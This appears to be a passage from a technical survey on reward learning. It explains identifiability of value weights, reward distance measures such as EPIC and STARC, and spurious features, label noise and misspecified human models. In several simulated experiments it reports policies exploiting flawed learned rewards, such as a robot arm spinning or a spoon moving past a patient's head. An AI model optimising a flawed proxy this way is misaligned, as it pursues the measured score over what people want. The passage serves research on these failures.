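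This is why the guarantee that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove, of the same preferences for every set of weights, requires one positive factor shared by all values. A shared factor stretches the difference between any two weighted totals but keeps its sign. If each value has its own factor bᵢ, the difference between two options becomes

w₁b₁ΔA₁ + … + wₘbₘΔAₘ

where ΔAᵢ is the difference in their scores on value i. These are the preferences of somebody with weights wᵢbᵢ, who is a different person unless all the factors are equal. Not every choice will change. With sustainability shrunk by a tenth, the driver with a ratio of 0.5 still takes route 2. But a driver with a ratio of 0.4, who also prefers route 2, now appears to prefer route 1, because the halfway point between the two has moved from 0.375 to about 0.42.

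One driver's ratio therefore can't be interpreted without its units, but comparisons between drivers are safer. If two drivers' ratios come from the same scores and one is double the other, it will still be double after any change of units. This is one reason the researchers want everyone to share a grounding.

### Same routes, different weights

Even with the units fixed and an almost perfect grounding, the weights may not be identifiable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on Roadworld, their simulated Shanghai road network. They simulated ten drivers with different weights on sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and inferred each driver's weights ten separate times. Each time, the learned policy visited exactly the same road segments as the driver's own policy, apart from ties between equally good routes. They also checked how often the inferred reward function gave the right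 preference between two randomly selected trips. The table shows five of the ten drivers, with the weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| True weights | Inferred weights | Correct preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
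| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The result is least accurate for the second driver. Efficiency loses a third of its weight, of which 0.148 goes to sustainability and a small amount to comfort. The learned grounding gave the right preference for every pair of test trips when combined with the true weights, so it did not cause the error.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues blame the correlation between the values, as fast roads here also tend to save fuel. For the same length, a residential road uses 20 units of fuel and 67 of time, while a primary road uses 12 and 14. Tertiary roads are an exception, since they use the least fuel (7) but are fairly slow (50). But every measure is also proportional to length, so a shorter route tends to be better on all three values.

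The exact weights have little effect on the drivers' trips here. The second and last drivers in the table assign a third of the total weight differently, one to efficiency and the other to sustainability. Yet over 1,000 sampled trips each, their average scores differ by at most 0.002 on each of the three values. No method could reliably distinguish these two drivers using such trips, so the nearly correct weights recovered for the last driver may have been luck.

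Correlation is probably only part of the explanation. In the firefighting simulation, the same method recovered the weights to within about 0.002, even though the learned grounding there was less accurate. The simulated firefighters choose with some randomness, so how often they take each action indicates how much better it is than the others. The drivers always take their best route, so each choice only rules out some weights, as route 2 ruled out ratios below 0.375. All the remaining weights fit the choices perfectly, and correlation widens their range. Noise in correlated features would distort the weights further, but the scores in Roadworld contain almost no noise.

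### Distances that ignore harmless differences

A researcher who tests a learning method on a known reward function needs a measure of error that ignores harmless differences. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposed one called EPIC, short for equivalent-policy invariant comparison, which does not require training a policy. Its first step replaces each reward by

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

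where E denotes an average over states S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Any shaping term in R cancels against the three averages. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, a correlation does not change if one rescales or shifts the numbers, so the distance ignores scale as well as shaping. It is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

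Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances that also ignore redistribution. One version works as follows:

1. Pick any fixed policy and compute V(s), its average return from each state. Replace each reward by the average of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the possible next states. This removes shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide all the results by the square root of the sum of their squares, which removes the scale.
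3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two resulting lists of numbers. It lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the fixed policy is to stay put in both A and B. V is then 10 in A and 20 in B under the true rewards, and 10 in A and −80 in B under the shaped rewards. Step 1 turns both columns of the table into the same four numbers, 0, 8, 0 and −11, so the distance is 0. Another reward function is correct except that it gives 0.5 instead of 2 for staying in B. For that function, Step 1 gives 0, −5.5, 0 and 4, and the distance from the true rewards is 0.99. Comparing the rewards directly would have been badly misleading, because the harmless function is off by as much as 100 and the harmful one by only 1.5.

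A small STARC distance limits the damage from using the learned reward. Let V₁ be the average return of a policy under the true reward and d the distance between the two functions. If policy π₂ scores at least as high as π₁ under the learned reward, then

V₁(π₁) − V₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max V₁ − min V₁) · d

where max V₁ and min V₁ are the true returns of the best and worst possible policies, and U is a constant that depends on the environment. Setting π₁ to the truly best policy and π₂ to the one the learner recommends turns the left side into regret. The bound also covers switches between inferior policies, so a learned function that has the right best policy but misorders the others still gets a distance above 0. There is a matching lower bound, which means that a large distance always implies that some switch would do serious harm. Because of U, though, a distance of 0.05 does not translate into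 a loss of 5 percent.

EPIC also has a bound, but it is proportional to the size of the true rewards instead of the range of possible returns, so it can be very loose. In the example, the shaped rewards reach 100, while returns from A range only from 0 to 18. But EPIC's bound holds for every transition rule, while a STARC distance applies to one environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* found that EPIC predicted how well policies would do even in unseen environments. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates the learned function on transitions outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. The paper proposes DARD, a distance that uses the transition rule to reduce this problem.

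Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared EPIC, DARD and STARC on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. Their correlations with regret were 0.778, 0.782 and 0.856 respectively. Larger environments require estimates from samples, which can be far off. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of itself was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is 0. The estimated distance to the exactly opposite function was 1.7, so the estimates still put the functions in the expected order.

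Both distances ignore scale, so applying either one to a grounding function one value at a time would not detect the error in the halved sustainability scores. The distance between the halved scores and the true ones would be 0, even though a driver with weights of 2 and 1 ends up on the wrong route. Detecting the error requires comparing the combined reward functions, using weights that people might hold.

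## Why do learned functions pick up the wrong features?

Even unlimited, error-free data can leave a reward function undetermined, and real data have further problems. There may be too few examples, or none from some kinds of situation. Some labels may be wrong, and the records may lack something that the person making the choice could see. The function may also be too simple to express what people want, or so flexible that it fits chance patterns in the sample.

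More data reduces random errors but not systematic ones. Random errors come from chance in which examples are sampled, so they shrink as the sample grows. If a driver takes the motorway on 80 percent of trips, a sample of 10 trips will typically miss that figure by about 13 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 by about 1.3. Systematic errors come from how the data are produced, so a new sample from the same source will have them too. For example, if every recorded trip took place in summer, ten thousand more summer trips will not show how the driver feels about icy roads.

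| Source of error | How it misleads the learner | Does more of the same data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Chance patterns look like preferences | Yes |
| Poor coverage | Nothing contradicts a wrong score in situations the data leave out | No |
| Wrong labels | Random slips blur the scores, and consistent mistakes shift them | With random slips, if the learner allows for them |
| Spurious features | A feature that goes along with the true reward gets some of its weight | If some examples separate the two |
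| Unobserved causes | Visible features get the credit for a hidden one | No |
| Model too weak | The function cannot express what people want | No |
| Model too flexible | The function fits chance patterns closely | Usually |

### Accurate on the test, wrong in use

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of these errors in functions learned from comparisons. The researchers used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it must scratch a spot on a patient's arm. Each task comes with a programmed reward function, which the researchers treated as the true one.

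They also simulated the preferences. They trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced some or all of its actions with random ones, which produced 324 trajectories ranging from skilled to chaotic. They paired every trajectory with every other, which gave 52,326 comparisons, and labeled the one with the higher true reward as preferred. They then trained a small neural network on these labels to learn a reward function, using the Bradley-Terry formula. For the test, they generated 60 more trajectories in the same way, which gave 1,770 pairs. Finally, they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps with three random seeds.

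| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pairs ranked correctly | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate of the policy trained on the learned reward | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Success rate of the policy trained on the true reward | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Learned reward earned by the policy trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward earned by the policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

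A policy can fail even with a good reward function if training doesn't find the behaviour that the function scores highest. The last two rows show that this wasn't the problem in the three tasks. In each one, the failing policy earned more learned reward than the successful one, so the reward function was wrong. In a fourth task, HalfCheetah, the policy training was at fault. There a simulated animal has to run, and the true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed, which was a direct input to the network. With the largest dataset, the learned function correctly scored the good policy higher, giving it 816 and the policy trained on that function only 191.

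In Feeding, the learned function used a signed difference in place of a distance. If d is the spoon's position relative to the mouth in centimetres, positive in front of the face and negative behind it, then the distance term should be −|d|, which is highest at the mouth, but the function learned −d. Almost all the training trajectories approached from the front, where the two are equal. At 10 centimetres behind the mouth, −|d| is −10 but −d is +10, which is higher than the 0 for feeding the patient. The policy therefore moved the spoon towards and even past the head. The test pairs came from the same mixture of behaviour as the training pairs, so they seldom exposed the mistake.

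The arm in Reacher learned to fold up and spin. In the training data, fast-moving states had slightly higher rewards on average, and the learned reward function gave speed a small positive weight. At ordinary speeds, the weight did little harm, and the function correctly scored a folded arm below one that reached the target. But the arm could spin so fast that even this small weight produced a large reward.

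More comparisons of the same kind helped only in Feeding, where the success rate rose from 0.06 with 780 comparisons to 0.44 with 7,140 and 0.60 with 52,326. This may be because larger samples include more of the rare trajectories that pass behind the head. Across the same sample sizes, Reacher's success rate went from 0.04 to 0.05 to 0.10, and Itch Scratching's never exceeded 0.013. In a preliminary attempt to improve coverage, the researchers repeatedly added comparisons involving the newest policy's behaviour, but after 50 rounds the policy still performed poorly despite a low test error.

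*CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar failure on a physical robot. Its visual reward functions separated successes from failures, and the success rate rose during training, but the robot also acted on the wrong object more often. Most early failures made little progress and scored low. Handling the wrong object looks like progress, so it scored higher, and training made it more common.

### Features that should not count, and causes nobody recorded

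Tien and colleagues then varied one condition at a time, starting with what they call distractors, inputs that play no part in the true reward. In Reacher, the true reward uses only the distance to the target and the force applied, so the distractors are the joint angles, joint speeds and target coordinates. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors removed, while accuracy on held-out pairs rose only slightly. In Feeding, removing distractors did not help, because the signed difference is a mishandled version of a feature that is part of the true reward.

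A feature can be irrelevant without being spurious. *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (2024) tests learners by adding many features made of random numbers. These features can match the preferences only by chance, and the match fades as the learner sees more comparisons. In Reacher, by contrast, the link between speed and reward comes from how the trajectories were produced, so it would persist in more trajectories produced the same way.

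Hiding a relevant feature hurt performance even more. When the reward function for Feeding could not observe the food, the success rate fell from 0.97 to 0.04. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. (The 0.97 is well above the 0.60 in the table, probably because this comparison used a larger network.) A policy trained on the true reward could not see the food either, yet it succeeded 99 percent of the time. A robot can therefore have enough information to do the task but not enough to learn why one attempt is better than another.

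Inverse reinforcement learning has the same weakness. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, the doctors seem to prefer B and to make a mistake 25 percent of the time. Under the exponential model of choice, a 75 to 25 split implies that B is better than A by log 3, or about 1.1, for every patient. More records would make that estimate more precise, but a policy based on it would still give a quarter of the patients the wrong treatment.

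Benac and colleagues assume instead that the doctors make good decisions, and compute the smallest unrecorded difference between patients that would make those decisions look near-optimal. This indicates how much information may be missing from the records, but not what that information is. The data alone do not show whether the doctors made poor decisions or the records are incomplete.

The hidden cause can also be a trait of the person judging the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that medical experts tend to ask a chatbot specialised questions and also tend to like answers full of jargon. A reward function learned without data on who is asking may therefore favour jargon in answers to such questions, whoever asks them.

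### Wrong labels

To study noise, Tien and colleagues replaced their perfect judge with four imperfect ones. One chose with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, one gave less weight to the earlier parts of a trajectory, one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10 percent of the time. Test accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse. Some functions with 99.5 percent validation accuracy led to worse policies than functions with 98.5 percent accuracy that were trained on less data.

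The result for the Bradley-Terry judge is surprising, because the learner assumes this kind of noise and, given unlimited data, could use it to measure the gaps in reward between trajectories. But the judge saw each pair only once and answered wrongly on fewer than 3 percent of them, which probably gave the learner too little information to do so. Measured by EPIC distance, the harm occurred on states from policy training, where the function learned from this judge was further from the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.164 against 0.130). On states from the training data, it was closer (0.136 against 0.165).

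The Bradley-Terry model assumes that judges err mostly on close pairs. A judge who errs equally often on easy and hard pairs produces labels that "no reward function can explain" (*Residual Reward Models*, 2025). Suppose trajectory A is better than B, B is better than C, and 10 percent of the labels on every pair are wrong. A 90 to 10 split implies a reward gap of log 9, or about 2.2, between A and B and between B and C, so the gap between A and C should be about 4.4. But the labels for A and C also split 90 to 10, which implies a gap of only 2.2. More labels would not fix the mismatch, but the learner can avoid it by assuming that a fixed share of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues did.

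Mistakes in practice may cluster on certain pairs. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compared clustered and evenly spread mistakes, using a method designed to filter out wrong labels. With 40 percent of labels wrong, a simulated runner earned 309 when the mistakes were spread evenly, but only 2 when they fell on pairs that the current reward function scored as nearly equal. The function has the most to learn from these pairs, and their true rewards may be far apart. But the effect depends on the task. For a simulated walker, the same clustering did less harm than evenly spread mistakes at error rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent.

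The percentage of wrong labels is a poor guide to the damage they do, because mistakes in comparing trajectories that really are alike can be almost harmless. In the same study, a small vision-language model compared images of a cart balancing a pole and was wrong 46 percent of the time, mostly on images that looked similar. The policy trained on its labels had a return of −201, whereas the same share of mistakes, spread evenly, led to a return of −2,237.

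### Too flexible or too weak

A larger network can represent more reward functions, including more wrong ones that fit the data. Tien and colleagues found that larger networks did worse with small datasets. With the largest dataset, performance on the Feeding task improved steadily as the network grew, but performance on Reacher improved at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. In one comparison, the larger network's learned reward was closer to the true reward on the training states (an EPIC distance of 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on states reached during policy training (0.707 against 0.598).

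Itch Scratching seems to have the opposite problem. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The network's inputs included every measurement needed to detect a scratch, but no policy learned to scratch, even when the researchers added data, enlarged the network, removed the distractors or used perfect labels. Performance rose sharply once they supplied a feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that the network learned simple patterns that hold throughout a trajectory and missed a rule that combines several conditions. If so, the learned function was too weak in practice, although the network was large enough in theory.

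### Which comparisons separate the features

Later studies show more precisely when additional data help. To test this, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful trajectories end with the agent stopped at the goal, so a learner may reward still water instead of reaching the goal, and a policy trained on that reward can stop anywhere.

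Whether this happened depended partly on the random seed. Standard preference learning failed in 6 of 25 runs that differed only in their seeds. Some runs still failed with 900 comparisons, three times the usual number. With 1,500, the results were about as consistent as those of the researchers' own method, which chooses trajectories to rank and derives further comparisons from the ranking. That method failed in 2 of 25 runs, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

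In these worlds, some trajectories separate still water from the goal, so a large enough sample can correct the error, but stronger correlations make these trajectories rarer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect on chatbot answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They set the true reward to one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and gave the learner only the texts and the resulting preferences.

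| Correlation between the two scores in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy with a negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

The ordinary test in the first row barely detects the problem. The correlation is 0.63 in the full dataset that these answers come from.

When two features always occur together, preference comparisons can't show which one the preference depends on. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward functions to prefer a simulated robot that handles the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour. In the pulling task, a function that worked from camera images ranked every ordinary test pair correctly, but only 5 percent after the researchers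 swapped the colours, so it had relied almost entirely on colour. A function that received size and colour as numbers still ranked 87 percent correctly after the swap. The form of the input seems to have affected which feature each function learned to rely on.

Adding comparisons changed little. On the picking task, one standard method was 57 percent correct after the swap with 200 comparisons per task, and 69 percent correct with 2,000. When each label came with the reason "the cube is larger", accuracy rose from 73 to 91 percent. Both the labels and the reasons were simulated. The same confusion can arise with text. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained a function to find the odd one out among foods, using sets with four items from one category, such as fruit. The function apparently learned to choose whatever was not a fruit, and it often did no better than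 guessing on other categories.

Another way to separate two features is to change one of them deliberately. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, taught a robot arm to stay away from a laptop that had a cup beside it. Moving the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the cup, and none of their four models learned from such corrections which object mattered. When they kept the arm's path fixed and moved the laptop, one model, which had a hand-built description of where each object was relative to the arm, learned a function close to the true one. The others learned too wide a zone or failed to connect the preference with the laptop, so learning the right function also required a suitable model.

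Demonstrations can similarly mislead when the teacher's attention is divided. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep it clear of a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to a person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) warn in *Asking Smarter Questions* that the weight inferred for the neglected feature is then misleading, and that weights on irrelevant objects reflect chance correlations. Their robot discards what it inferred about the neglected features and asks about them directly. In a user study, this improved the recovered reward, as did telling people which features to attend to.

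### When offline training hides the error

Tien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues learned the reward offline, meaning from a fixed dataset, but then let the policy explore a simulator. If the policy also has to learn from a fixed dataset, a wrong reward may do no visible harm. Li, Misra and Kolobov (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, obtained good policies on many standard datasets with a reward of zero everywhere, and even with the true reward multiplied by −1. Offline methods are pessimistic about actions that the data do not cover, so they keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which is enough to produce a good policy if most of that behaviour is competent.

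A good offline policy is weak evidence that the learned reward is right. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that on many benchmarks, replacing every reward with zero or another constant worked as well as or better than the true reward. Datasets with highly varied behaviour or several tasks mixed together revealed errors better. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore checks that zero, random and reversed rewards lead to worse policies on a dataset before using it to compare methods.

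### Programs as judges

Most of these experiments used a program to judge the trajectories. Because the researchers know the true reward, they can measure the error exactly, and when the labels are perfect, they can rule out careless judging as the cause of the failures. But the results do not measure how often the same failures would occur with people. At ten seconds per comparison, one person would need about 145 hours to label the 52,326 pairs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that people also have no true reward in front of them as they judge. They may overlook spilled food, or penalize a spoon behind the head much more heavily than the programmed reward does. The simulated mistakes follow formulas the researchers chose, so they are not evidence of which mistakes people make.

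*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares programmed and human judges using one learning method on seven datasets. The average score was 78.6 with programmed judges and 75.5 with human ones. The difference was less than 4 points on five datasets, but on one involving a simulated walker the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 with human judges. These scores measure the final policies, which were trained offline, so they do not show whether the human labels led the reward functions to different features.

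## What happens when the learner misjudges how people choose?

A learner can have the right features and plenty of accurate records and still infer the wrong preferences, because behaviour also depends on how far ahead people plan, what they believe about the world and which options they notice. Most methods represent all these influences with one behavioural model, in which people choose the best option or, with some noise, choose better options more often. If people consistently depart from that model, the learner can fit the departure only by changing the reward function, so it treats a mistake or a habit as a preference.

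### A short-sighted person in a small grid

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulate a person on a frozen lake of 25 cells. The person loses 10 points for falling into a hole, and two cells hold rewards between 0 and 4. The ice is slippery, so a step goes in the intended direction only 80 percent of the time. A person who plans far ahead walks around the hole towards the larger reward. A person who plans only a few steps ahead goes to the smaller reward nearby, because their plan doesn't reach as far as the larger one.

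In a simpler example, nobody slips, the small reward is worth 1 and is two steps away, the large one is worth 4 and is six steps away, and the discount factor is 0.9. From the starting point, the large reward is worth 4 × 0.9⁶, or 2.13, and the small one 0.81. Someone who looks four steps ahead takes the small one. A learner that assumes the person made a complete plan can explain this choice only if the large reward is at most 1.5 times the small one, when it is really four times as large. A robot that starts from the same cell and optimises the inferred reward will also take the small one, with a regret of 1.32. It makes this mistake even though it can easily plan six steps ahead, because the learner mistook the person's short-sightedness for a preference.

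A learner that accounted for the four-step limit would infer that the small reward is worth something, but nothing about the large one. More walks would not correct a learner that didn't account for the limit, because every walk repeats the same bias.

A good fit to the data does not show that the inferred reward function is correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the maximum-entropy model can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring, but that the reward function inferred this way need not be the person's own. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, treating a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the learner's initial beliefs.

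### Does a nearly correct model give a nearly correct reward?

No one has an exact model of human choice, so it matters how quickly the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one pessimistic theorem about this and one optimistic one.

They measure the error in the model with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a single state it is

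D = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

where p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and q(a) is the probability the learner's model would give that action if it had the true reward. D is zero when the two agree. If a driver takes the motorway on 80 percent of trips and the model predicts 75 percent, D is 0.007. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the inferred parameters, θ̃, and the true ones, θ*.

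The pessimistic theorem applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any dataset and any limit on D, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible. Each action in the dataset is also the one this person was most likely to take.

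The proof works backwards from the dataset, using a hypothetical person who overvalues exactly the recorded actions. In the paper's example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ is near 0 if they like low numbers and near 1 if they like high ones. The dataset is a single choice, the number 1, so the learner infers a θ near 1. But the person might like low numbers and have a bias that makes them a billion times more likely to pick from an interval around 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they pick from it less than once in a thousand choices, so D barely changes, but the choice in the dataset happens to be one of those rare ones.

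Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice. The bias has to match the recorded actions exactly without affecting almost identical ones, which is not how short-sightedness works.

The optimistic theorem is

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D]

where the left side is an average over datasets and the right side an average over the states the person visits. It requires strong log-concavity: if one plots the log probability of any action against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. This must hold both for the person and for the assumed model.

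With unlimited data, the learner picks the θ̃ at which its model fits best. Because of the curvature, the fit at θ* is worse than this best fit by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². But the fit at θ* is worse than a perfect fit by only D, so (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖² is at most D.

For the driver above, suppose θ is the difference in value between the motorway and the other route. Its true value is 1.10, for which the model predicts the motorway on 75 percent of trips. The driver actually takes it on 80 percent, so the learner infers a difference of 1.39, a squared error of 0.083. With two options, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. If the learner considers only differences that keep p between 0.2 and 0.8, then c is 0.16 and the theorem limits the squared error to 0.088, just above the actual error. If the learner allows p to reach 0.99, c drops to 0.0099 and the limit rises to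 1.4, so the guarantee is weak when choices are highly predictable.

Log-concavity can fail if raising a reward makes an action less attractive at first and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues describe a nine-cell grid in which the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best action only when θ is below 4 or above 6. A person who goes up might therefore have a θ of 2 or 8, and a slight error in the model could switch the learner's estimate from one to the other.

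Even when the theorem applies, its limit can be too loose to be useful. For a short-sighted person, the researchers show that the average D is at most

2|A| R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, γ̃ is the discount factor the learner assumes and γ* is the person's own. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500. The formula guarantees that the divergence vanishes as the two discount factors converge, but it gives little idea of how large the error is before then.

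### Simulated and real biases

Hong and colleagues therefore also measured the errors. In three grids of 8 by 4 cells, reaching the goal was worth 3, stopping at a waypoint was worth 1, and lava trapped anyone who entered it. Thirty percent of moves went in an unintended direction. The learner inferred the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Short-sighted people favoured the nearby waypoint, which made the goal look less valuable. People who underestimated the chance of slipping headed for the goal despite the lava, which made the goal look more valuable. For both biases, the error in the reward grew less than proportionally with D, and a small D did not lead to a large error.

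They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, and each dataset had 10,000 observations. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished learning to play.

The researchers also recorded 10 real people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings, then blended it into the learner's model in increasing proportions. The larger the policy's share, the more accurately the learner inferred the pad's position.

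These results are encouraging, but the tests were fairly easy. Each had only one unknown number, so the learner could not confuse one preference with another. In the last test, the researchers could improve the model by adding the behaviour it had to explain. An engineer usually cannot do this, because it would require knowing how people behave under every reward they might have.

### What the standard models tolerate

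Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a behavioural model robust to a certain deviation if a learner using the model still infers a reward function equivalent to the true one when people deviate from the model in that way. This must hold for every possible true reward function. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

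| Assumed behaviour | Deviations that keep the best policies right | Deviations that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational: takes better actions more often | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A different noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A different noise level |

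The second and third models both use exponential formulas, but the second values an action as if the person will choose perfectly from then on, while the third allows for randomness in later choices too. The short-sighted person on the lake deviates too far for any of the guarantees to hold, because the action they take most often is not the best one.

A wrong noise level only changes the scale of the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes, so it is harmless.

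A wrong discount factor is a more serious problem. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the error with a STARC distance, which is 0 if two reward functions rank policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. They proved that with any mismatch in the discount factor, however small, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated reward functions. In 2023, they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to nearly correct policies.

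A journey with one optional stop shows how this can happen. Going directly to the destination is worth 1. Going via the stop is worth nothing on the first leg and 2 on the second. The traveller's discount factor is 0.90, so the journey via the stop is worth 1.80. From how often the traveller chooses it, the learner correctly infers that it is worth 0.80 more than the direct one. But the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.91, and two of the many reward functions that would then fit are these:

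| | First leg | Second leg | Total at 0.91 | Total at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.80 |
| Ordinary guess | 0 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| Extreme guess | −91 | 101.98 | 1.80 | 0.78 |

Both guesses fit the traveller's choices perfectly at the assumed discount factor. The ordinary guess is off by 1 percent. At the traveller's real discount factor, the extreme guess makes the direct journey better. Its large numbers are a form of potential shaping, which cancels out only if the discount factor is exactly right.

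A wrong transition rule causes the same problem through redistribution. In an example by Skalse and Abate, people on a grid slip, so a move to the right goes straight, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. A reward of 1 for all three outcomes is then equivalent to −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, because both average 1. If the learner assumes that nobody slips, it expects only the straight move, which is worth 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

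They also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can be enough to cause large errors in the inferred reward function. If one driver takes the motorway on 51 percent of trips and another on 49 percent, the exponential model gives them opposite preferences. Their behaviour is almost the same, but the STARC distance between their reward functions is 1. The theorem still holds if every reward function must have the same overall size, because shaping can make up nearly all of that size and leave the real differences as small as before.

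### Why the two groups disagree

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they use different measures of distance. For the two drivers, the inferred differences in value between the routes are 0.04 and −0.04, so the squared distance used by Hong and colleagues is only 0.0064. The STARC distance is as large as it can be, because one driver's best policy is the other's worst. If the two drivers were confused, each would lose only 0.04 per trip, but that is all they could gain by choosing the better route.

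Skalse and Abate object that squared distance can be small between opposite reward functions and large between equivalent ones. They also object to two of the assumptions behind the optimistic theorem. One is that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. The other is log-concavity, which they call "rather opaque" because Hong and colleagues do not establish how often it holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge all three limitations.

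The pessimistic results of Skalse and Abate are also limited, because they describe the worst case. A model fails their test if it goes wrong on even one pair of reward functions, however unlikely that pair is. The extreme guess in the table is enough to make the model fail. That guess was not a candidate in Hong and colleagues' experiments, because the only unknown was one number. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions can help. For example, if only a single transition has a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best.

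How much a slightly wrong model matters therefore depends on how much freedom the learner has. As with changes in the environment, a weighted sum of a few fixed scores leaves little room for extreme guesses, while a neural network that can give any reward to any transition leaves a lot. Neither theory shows that the inferred reward will be accurate when the model is badly wrong. The learner on the frozen lake had only two numbers to infer and still got their ratio wrong by a factor of more than two.

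### Options the person never considered

People can also choose sensibly from fewer options than the learner thinks they had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, without noticing that the shop also sells a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

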